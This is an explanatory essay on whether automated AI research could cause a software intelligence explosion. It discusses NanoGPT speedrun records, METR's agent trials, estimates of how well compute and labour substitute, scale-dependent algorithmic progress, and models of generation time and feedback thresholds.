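Another limit is that randomly allocated budgets would show only what more staff or compute achieves at the present level of technology, which depends on λ and on how well one input replaces the other. Researchers can observe the depletion of ideas, β, only as the technology improves, so they have to follow one problem through many improvements and record how much staff and compute each one required.

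### A contest with a public ledger

The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to such a record. Contestants try to train a small language model to the quality of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, and anyone can inspect the code behind each record time. METR (2026) counted 77 record times by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 6.5-fold a year.

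That is faster than most estimates for language models in general, partly because the early records used ideas that already existed. One record cut the time by about a third by combining two well-known techniques. Other records came from new research. Muon, an improved method for adjusting a network's weights during training, cut the time by 21 percent in October 2024. Several companies have since used it to train far larger models.

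To find out how much work progress takes, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each training-speed record since January 2025. Both methods suggest that speeding up training by 1 percent takes very roughly 16 hours of skilled work, worth about $2,500. At that rate, halving the training time would take around 1,100 hours.

The effort needed for each percentage gain doesn't seem to have risen, although METR expected it to. Both the average gain per record and the effort behind each record have stayed roughly steady. Taken literally, constant effort per percentage gain means that β is close to zero, which would make r very large.

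There are several reasons not to take this result literally. Contributors often build on published papers, so their hours leave out part of the effort. Better AI tools may have hidden a rise in difficulty by making each hour more productive. Two interviews and a language model's guesses are also weak evidence of a trend, and METR calls the model's estimates very speculative. Still, the contest doesn't support the view that small-scale AI research has already run out of improvements to find.

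### Apples within reach

The picture changes when AI agents do the work alone. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an algorithm to a tree whose apples are the undiscovered improvements. A person can reach every apple, though slowly. An agent is cheaper and faster, but it can reach only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then:

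apples left = h · e^(−p_H·x_H − p_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−p_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and p_H and p_A are the rates at which they find the apples they can reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can reach, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can reach.

Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples. Each $1,000 of human work finds about a tenth of the remaining apples, and agents search their part of the tree five times as fast.

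| Spending | Apples picked by humans alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

An agent that outperforms a person on a $1,000 budget therefore can't replace ten people on a $10,000 budget, and running it a second time achieves little. In this example, it is best to spend about the first $2,000 on agents and the rest on people. After the agents finish, people pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Agents provide a one-time gain, and the next gain requires a model that can reach higher apples.

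The rest of the literature usually follows the Jones equation, which represents the state of technology as a single number, A, and assumes that all research effort draws on one pool of ideas. Under that assumption, an r estimated from human work also applies to AI workers. But if agents find only shallow improvements, a larger AI workforce will quickly exhaust its part of the pool, and its returns will fall much faster than the human record suggests.

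The challenge applies mainly to the period before full automation. Eth and Davidson's argument starts when AI can do everything that human researchers do, and by then the agents in the apple-picking model can reach the whole tree. Progress in that model can also accelerate before then, if each generation of AI makes a larger improvement than the last one did. Whether that happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just out of reach, and Cunningham and Shetty call this part of their model a proof of concept. They also leave out people working with AI, which is how most AI research now happens.

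Their evidence for shallow picking is mostly a collection of cases. Two AI-assisted records in the NanoGPT contest came from replacing slow code with faster library calls and merging two operations on the chip, for gains of about 1 percent each. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar small model over two days. It kept around 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy said he had missed these improvements himself, but that they weren't novel research. Cunningham and Shetty mention both a week and a month of professional work as the length of task agents could handle in March 2026, so the measurement was still imprecise.

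### Where agents stop being worth the money

METR turned this idea into a measurement in July 2026. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves exactly as much as people would with the same money. In the apple example, this is $4,400. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR ran six expensive trials on the NanoGPT contest, starting from a record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could run experiments continuously on four powerful computers, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most trials. Because training times vary by chance, METR retested the agents' results. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70 percent of them.

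After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between zero and $3,000. At the human cost of $2,500 per percentage point of speed-up, even the best agent was worth using only up to a speed-up of about 1.2 percent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares this with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest.

METR considers its setup wasteful and expects that a better one would make each improvement much cheaper. It doubts that this would raise the maximum speed-up, because the agents' progress had levelled off, as the apple-picking model predicts. The horizon is less certain, since the human price could be far off. Earlier AI contributions may also have used up some of the easy improvements before the trials began. An error in the other direction is possible too, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on this contest.

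The result will also become outdated quickly. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The trials show how fast returns fell for a particular set of models, and a more capable new model would be able to make improvements that those models could not.

### From a two-minute contest to the frontier

The contest's main advantage is that everyone agrees on what counts as progress, which avoids most of the usual arguments about measuring software efficiency. People and agents can also attempt the same problem from the same starting point. Muon's later success shows that a discovery made on a tiny model can matter for leading ones.

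But the target also removes much of what makes frontier research difficult. Contestants don't have to decide which abilities a model should have or how to measure them. A faster way to train GPT-2 doesn't produce a better AI researcher, so gains in the contest don't feed back into the research. A contest on a small model would also miss part of any efficiency gain that grows with scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which uses the contest to measure algorithmic progress, cites experiments in which innovations from 2012 to 2023 brought larger efficiency gains to models that used more compute.

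The biggest difference between the contest and frontier research is the cost of checking an idea. A training run in the contest takes less than two minutes, so contestants can test hundreds of ideas cheaply, even though they must average many runs to rule out luck. That suits agents, which do well when they can try many small changes and keep the ones that work. Some frontier research is similar, such as making a finished model run faster. But a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing power before it knows whether a new pretraining method works in a leading model.

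## Whether acceleration can continue without more computing power

AI companies already spend heavily on this kind of checking. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 by calculating the training cost of each model it released between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs that produced the released models.

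The rest paid for work that customers never saw directly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that were never released. It also reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. OpenAI probably spent an even smaller share on final runs in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company's projected spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion, although the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

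Producing data and training unreleased models isn't quite the same as testing ideas, so experiments in the strict sense use less than nine tenths of the total compute, but still enough to matter. If a company gained millions of automated researchers but no new chips, each could run far fewer experiments than a human researcher can now. The pace of research would then depend on how well additional thinking makes up for scarce experiments, which we can't infer from the amount of compute spending.

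### How well labour replaces compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, which replaces labour in the Jones equation. K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI, both measured as multiples of their present amounts. The weight γ (gamma) is compute's share of the contribution to research effort at the starting point. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Economists use the same measure for weak links among research tasks. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas case.

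Suppose both inputs have equal weight, compute stays fixed at 1, and labour rises to 100. If σ is 0.5, both exponents in the formula equal −1, so F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 1, F is the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ is 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5·√100)², or about 30. Depending on σ, a hundredfold increase in researchers can therefore make research about twice as fast or about 30 times as fast.

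The gap widens as labour grows:

| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 250,500 | no limit |

If σ is below one, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress, but the limit can be so high that it hardly matters at first. For example, at σ = 0.83, a company with a hundred times the labour gets more than half the speed-up it would get at σ = 1.

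### What four companies' spending suggests

For a long time, researchers had to take their values of σ for AI research from other industries. Davidson reports in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

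Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate from AI companies themselves. They began by working out what an explosion on fixed chips would require once AI can replace human researchers:

- If σ is above one, the condition is the familiar one, returns to research (r) above 1.
- If σ is exactly one, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). That is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight, and 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess.
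- If σ is below one, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas get harder to find. An explosion would need ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case a fixed team of humans could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Their method relies on how companies react to prices. If a company buys the cheapest mix of compute and researchers that will do the research it wants, then:

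compute per researcher = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

When compute gets cheaper, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI's records of notable models, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. The best wage data came from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, and they filled the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites. They had hardly any data on research compute. According to one news report, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and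 they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or roughly double that after allowing for guesswork in the data. At a σ of 2.58, halving the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use six times as much compute per researcher. Research labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not stop an acceleration.

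For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu changed only the measure of research input. They used the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute, because leading models keep growing and an experiment that is informative about them has to grow too. (They allowed for results that carry over from smaller experiments, but that advantage doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays constant.) They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

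The two results conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their budgets towards compute, as they would if it were a good substitute for people. Over the same years, training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

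Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The second assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't be used to tell whether companies ran fewer of them as the price rose, and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, though the news report probably counted many preparatory runs as training. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate, but OpenAI's spending in 2025 suggests that the ratio changes.

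The first estimate falls to about 1.5 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when the authors calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. The difference might take a long time to show in practice, because with equal weights an estimate of 0.89 caps the speed-up at roughly 300 times.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first version has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the calculation should have left σ unchanged. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They point to problems with the data and say it is also unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. Randomised trials like those Ho and Whitfill propose could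 help, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest making them cheaper by using AI agents instead of people.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but for now leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training prevents an intelligence explosion.

### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing, because clever researchers can save compute in many ways. They can run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, design each one to answer more questions, and come up with better ideas to test. They can also speed up the code at every level, so that each experiment needs less chip time. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, and it would gain much less from making every step more efficient.

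Some ways of improving AI also need few large experiments. Researchers might make substantial progress by improving the scaffolding around a model, for example, or its training data. Davidson points out that only one such approach has to work, whereas in the production function a shortage of either input slows all progress.

He also doubts that estimates from other industries extend to an intelligence explosion. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. Most also cover short periods. Over longer periods σ looks closer to one, perhaps because firms find new ways to use the inputs they have. Automated researchers that think fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

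The usual estimates also leave out the effect of making workers smarter or faster, and count only the effect of adding more of them. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If this small sample's guess is right, better labour would speed up progress a lot without new chips.

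However, doubts about extrapolation apply to any value of σ, high or low. Forethought puts the most likely range at about 0.83 to 1, mainly because lower values imply a limit on the speed of software progress that Davidson finds implausibly low. He considers it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up today's software progress by less than a factor of 10, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up by less than a factor of 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what abundant labour could do, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

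He also assumes equal weights when he converts σ to a ceiling. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 drops from 32 to about 8, which is below the level he finds believable. Readers would then have to either assume a higher σ to keep the ceiling he finds believable or keep his σ and accept less acceleration.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't block an explosion in its early stages but could do so after efficiency has risen by a few orders of magnitude. Limited compute would still slow the early stages, though. With a thousand times the labour and equal weights, research is 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83. His earlier work with Eth assumed σ = 1, which he now thinks was probably a bit too high. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without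 more hardware.

### Do small experiments predict large models?

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the production function double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The condition for acceleration is then again r above 1, even if labour and experiments are poor substitutes.

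Efficiency gains can make up for a lack of additional computing power only if experiments on models of a given ability stay useful as the leading models improve. Suppose a company tests ideas on models a tenth the size of its leading one. If efficiency doubles and the company uses the gain to train a better leading model with the same compute, a test at a tenth of the size takes as much compute as before. The company can run more experiments at the old level of ability, but no more near the new frontier.

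Davidson has two answers. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen sharply. If the number of these experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it hasn't.

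The second answer is good evidence against a σ close to zero, but it depends on a worldwide total. Leading companies may have increased their share of the world's chips fast enough to keep running large experiments. In 2024, OpenAI's other research compute was nine times what its final training runs used, so the companies that matter most may not yet have faced a shortage of near-frontier experiments.

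In at least one well-known case, small experiments misled the field. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule, known as Kaplan scaling after its lead author, for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later work traced the original error partly to the small models used in the experiments. The two rules are about equally efficient at the scale Kaplan's team studied, and the difference appears only in larger models.

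### Software gains that need large training runs

The estimate by Ho and co-authors implies a 22,000-fold gain in the pretraining efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the main innovations of the period.

Most individual changes made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested changes made it 7.9 times as efficient, compared with almost 22 times if their separate gains had multiplied. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and two further techniques raised the total to about 76 times, leaving a gap of nearly 300-fold.

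Larger models explained much of the difference. The researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. To reach a modest level of quality, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. To reach a higher level, it needed a twenty-ninth, and at the compute budgets of 2017 its advantage was about 77-fold. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute budgets, even with no further improvement to the design.

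Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6-fold to everything else they measured. Together these multiply to about 3,400-fold. The first two gains both depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

For a small model, by contrast, software may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the period, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

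If these results are right, some of what researchers record as software progress is growth in compute. When models with the same modern design are trained on growing amounts of compute, their efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so efficiency isn't rising. Estimating r from the LSTM comparison therefore means crediting researchers with gains that came from buying chips and would stop if the company stopped buying them.

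However, the study extrapolates a long way. The largest model in its experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), which is tiny by current standards, and small changes in the measured trend make a large difference at the amounts of computing power used in 2023. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. The study's estimate still differs from the earlier one by a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested innovations might explain. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning models and reinforcement learning that have driven much recent progress.

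The total is 2.1-fold progress a year, less than the 2.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues list from the same research for the largest models. If research effort triples every year, the lower figure implies an r of about 0.7 instead of 0.8.

The results only partly support Davidson's hope of learning from small experiments. Most of the minor changes helped about as much at every size tested, so a small experiment would have measured their value correctly. The Transformer was already ahead in small models, so a researcher testing only those would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value. Small experiments would have missed the advantage of Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better, and a company would never find these without large runs.

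### If training compute stops growing

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much could depend on this. Researchers usually equate capability, C, with effective compute, where T is training compute:

C = A · T

With T fixed, a tenfold improvement in A makes C ten times as large, and a further tenfold improvement does the same again. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them:

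C = min(A, T) · T

The expression min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose A and T both start at 100, so C is 10,000. If automated researchers raise A to 1,000 on the same chips, C stays at 10,000, because T is now the smaller number. If the company then expands its training compute tenfold, C rises to a million. The better algorithms do not raise C until the new chips arrive, but then C is ten times what it would have been with the old algorithms.

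In this extreme case, an automated research staff could therefore keep making discoveries without its models getting any better. Real progress presumably lies between the two formulas, since even small models have gained from better algorithms. The closer it is to the second, the more a software explosion depends on a growing supply of chips.

Even if capability stalled, companies could still make existing models run on less computing power. In another appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of training a model from the efficiency of running it. If models take less computing power to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers, which can work on both kinds of efficiency. This second feedback loop could make progress accelerate when the first is too weak to do so alone. They think the second loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's trials soon stopped making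 further gains. It would also do little for capability if the remaining gains in training needed larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that anything that limits compute, such as new regulation or a shortage of energy or chips, could also substantially slow software progress. But they studied a period when compute was growing very fast, so researchers had much more reason to look for methods that worked well in large models than for methods that got the most out of a fixed budget. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may be why most of the gains depended on scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips would direct its researchers towards different problems, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

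The 31-fold speed-up in the NanoGPT contest gives this reply some support. In less than two years, contestants who aimed directly at small-scale efficiency achieved a larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small models over more than a decade. The two figures measure different things, since the contest gain is in time rather than computing operations. The early contestants could also borrow ideas that others had developed on much larger budgets.

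It is harder to know whether the same effort would produce more capable AI with a fixed number of chips, rather than cheaper copies of existing AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to measure software efficiency at several scales. If new algorithms helped small training runs as much as large ones, that would suggest progress could continue on the chips a company already has.

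## How long each round of improvement takes, and where acceleration ends

Even with enough chips, a new algorithm rarely speeds up research immediately, because a company may first have to train a model with it, test the model and put it to work. The Jones equation leaves out this delay. It treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in software efficiency immediately enlarges the AI workforce. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord works out what changes if improvement comes in rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time, meaning the time before an improvement starts helping to make the next one.

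### Which growth reaches infinity

Ord begins with continuous growth, but with a more general equation than Jones's:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f can be any rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of A. In the basic model of automated research, f(A) is A raised to a power. If A rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb from the starting level A₀ gives the date t* at which A becomes infinite:

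t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The curve has a vertical asymptote at t* if the integral is finite; otherwise, A is finite at every date, however steep the curve gets.

Suppose f(A) = A², A starts at 1 and time is in years. Going from 1 to 10 takes 0.9 years, from 10 to 100 takes 0.09 years, and so on, so A becomes infinite after one year. With f(A) = A, which is ordinary exponential growth, every tenfold increase takes 2.3 years, so A keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

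Between these two cases lies

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. With natural logarithms, A squares itself every 0.69 years, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion. But the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity, which would take infinitely many squarings.

Ord thinks this equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes a little more when there are more of them to learn from. But if growth is continuous, the equation describes only a narrow case. Raising A to the power 1.001 instead of multiplying it by log A restores the asymptote, and even slight depletion of ideas could slow growth to exponential or slower.

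The integral covers every level of A up to infinity, but researchers can measure returns only at levels AI has already reached. Returns above one are therefore evidence of an explosion, not proof. A rising growth rate isn't proof either. If A grows by 10 percent one month and 20 percent the next, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

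### Improvement in rounds

If improvement comes in rounds, the equation becomes

A after the round = A before the round + f(A before the round)

Suppose every round takes six months. Ten years then contain 20 rounds, each of which adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after ten years. The same holds for any other date, no matter how large the gains are. If A starts at 1 and each round adds f(A) = A², the first five rounds take A to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Those five rounds take two and a half years, while the continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months.

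If each round takes half as long as the one before (6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on), the rounds never take more than 12 months in total, however many there are. Infinitely many rounds therefore fit into a year, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only 1 to it.

It isn't enough for the rounds to get shorter and shorter. They have to shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite:

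| Length of successive rounds, in months | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Time for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, ... | 5 years | 500 years | no limit |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2, ... (6 divided by the number of the round) | 18 months | 45 months | no limit |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, ... | just under 12 months | just under 12 months | 12 months |

Ord proves that growth in rounds has a vertical asymptote exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. If the rounds shorten too slowly for their total time to be finite, bigger gains can't produce an asymptote.

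The first condition is very hard to meet in practice. In the twentieth round of the halving example, a company would have to develop, build and deploy a new generation of AI in about 30 seconds. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the squaring example, the fifth round contains almost eleven doublings, so the doubling time averages 17 days, even though the round still takes six months. Doubling times that shrink towards zero show that growth is faster than exponential, but growth can have an asymptote only if generation times also shrink towards zero.

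Once rounds can't get any shorter, the shape of growth depends on the gain per round. Growth becomes linear if each round adds the same amount to A, or exponential if each round multiplies A by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible. He sketches a path in which progress starts at the human pace, accelerates while automation shortens the rounds, continues at a fast but steady exponential pace, and levels off as software approaches its limits.

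That steady pace could still be extreme. If A doubles every round and the shortest possible round is a month, A grows about 4,000-fold a year. Hardly anyone expected a literal infinity, so Ord's result does little to make an explosion less worrying. It mainly shows where a hyperbola would stop fitting and gives outsiders a quantity to track, the generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it.

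### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a model of whether small improvements grow or fade. The model has a threshold like that of an epidemic, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Its reproduction number is:

reproduction number = feedback gain ÷ hardening rate

The feedback gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. The hardening rate is how much the same improvement lowers that productivity by using up easy ideas. If a 1 percent improvement raises research productivity by 0.6 percent through feedback and lowers it by 0.4 percent through hardening, the reproduction number is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5.

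In the basic model of fully automated research, the feedback gain is λ and the hardening rate is β, so the reproduction number equals the returns to research, r. Burtsev adds the delay before a gain feeds back and the share of the potential gain that survives development, since AI-written code that fails its tests does not improve the next model.

Above one, small gains amplify. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company 1 percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the discovery can put it at most about 1.5 percent ahead after six months and 2.25 percent ahead after a year. The general limit is:

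shortest doubling time = delay × ln 2 ÷ ln(reproduction number)

In this example, the extra gain from the discovery takes 0.86 years, or about ten months, to double. Capability as a whole may be growing much faster.

The table applies Burtsev's equation to the same example at different speeds of progress.

| Pace of progress | Doubling time of the extra gain without delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
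|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Growth rate 10 times as high | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| Growth rate 100 times as high | 12 days | 11 months |
| No limit on the pace | no time at all | 10 months |

The delay hardly matters when the pace is slow, but it matters more than anything else when the pace is fast. Amplification can then speed up much further only if the delay shortens or the reproduction number rises.

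Fast progress alone doesn't show that the reproduction number has passed one. A company that buys more chips and hires more people will advance faster, but in Burtsev's basic model this changes neither the feedback gain nor the hardening rate. A company can also pass the threshold unnoticed. In the first row of the table, the extra gain takes four years to double, which would look like ordinary progress. To tell whether a company has passed the threshold, researchers would have to measure feedback and hardening over several rounds of development. Burtsev found no direct estimates of either, and his half-year delay is an assumption.

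The reproduction number can also fall. As AI nears the limits of a particular approach, research gets harder more quickly, until feedback can no longer keep up. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number rises slightly above one and drops below it again well before AI reaches human level. Even so, that short phase brings human-level AI after 13 years instead of 24, and superintelligence after 25 years instead of 96. The dates mean little, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration and set the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys.

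Measuring a single company could miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so gains fade inside both. If each company's improvements also help the other with a strength of 0.4, through published papers or shared tools, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1 and gains amplify.

### Can retraining get faster?

According to Ord, a round of improvement can take seconds to redesign a scaffold, months to develop a better pretraining method, or decades to build a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. If training a leading model takes about three months and nothing else causes delay, a reproduction number of 1.5 lets an extra gain double every five months at best.

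Many improvements don't need a new full-scale training run. Davidson and Houlden list several ways to run an existing model more cheaply, such as sending easy tasks to smaller models, removing some of its parameters, storing numbers less precisely, and reusing calculations when an agent rereads the same text. A company can use the savings to run more AI researchers straight away. Fine-tuning and better scaffolding can also make an existing model more capable.

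*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes another quick route to improvement. An AI agent can write a software tool, a proof or a set of notes that other agents can use as soon as they read it. The researchers compare this to human culture, which has recently expanded what people can do far more than genetic change has. Developers can later train the next model on the best of this material, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned from its own games.

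These short rounds probably can't cause an intelligence explosion by themselves. Ord doubts that an agent could get far by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold while the model stays the same. Davidson and Houlden also suspect that returns to fine-tuning and scaffolding diminish steeply without a new base model. Quick improvements may therefore add progress between training runs without replacing those runs.

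Eth and Davidson answer that training runs could get shorter. As Ord describes their argument, each generation of AI could find ways to train and run the next one slightly faster, so the time between generations would keep falling. They don't claim this could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that ends the acceleration early.

A company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't also use it to make the model more capable. Cutting a three-month run to a day takes a 90-fold gain, or six and a half doublings of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden include this tradeoff in a variant of their simulation. Every time the pace of software progress doubles, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it doubles after six in this variant.

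Including retraining made almost no difference to their results. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was 19 percent with retraining and 17 percent without it. The effect is small partly because the acceleration in their model is already mild. With an r of 2.5, each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last instead of 88 percent. When progress slows, training runs can also get longer again, which softens the slowdown.

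The variant may still make retraining look too easy. A shorter run on the same chips uses less training compute, and much of the past gain in pretraining efficiency seems to have appeared only in large runs. The shorter run could therefore lose some of the efficiency that made it possible. The AI Futures Project also found a clearer effect from training time than Davidson and Houlden did. Its estimated chance of a very fast explosion fell when it added training time to its model.

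### How far software could improve

If retraining doesn't end the acceleration, the limits of software eventually will. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI able to automate all AI research will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below those limits. They measure this gap as the increase in training compute that would match the capability gains still possible from better software alone.

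They use human learning as a halfway point. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume for illustration that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸. If the two are equally good at research, the human learned with a ten-thousandth of the computation. They put the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude because both numbers are uncertain.

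They then ask how much more efficient than a human a learning system could be:

| Possible advantage over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| No time spent learning irrelevant things | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
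| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the advantages may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

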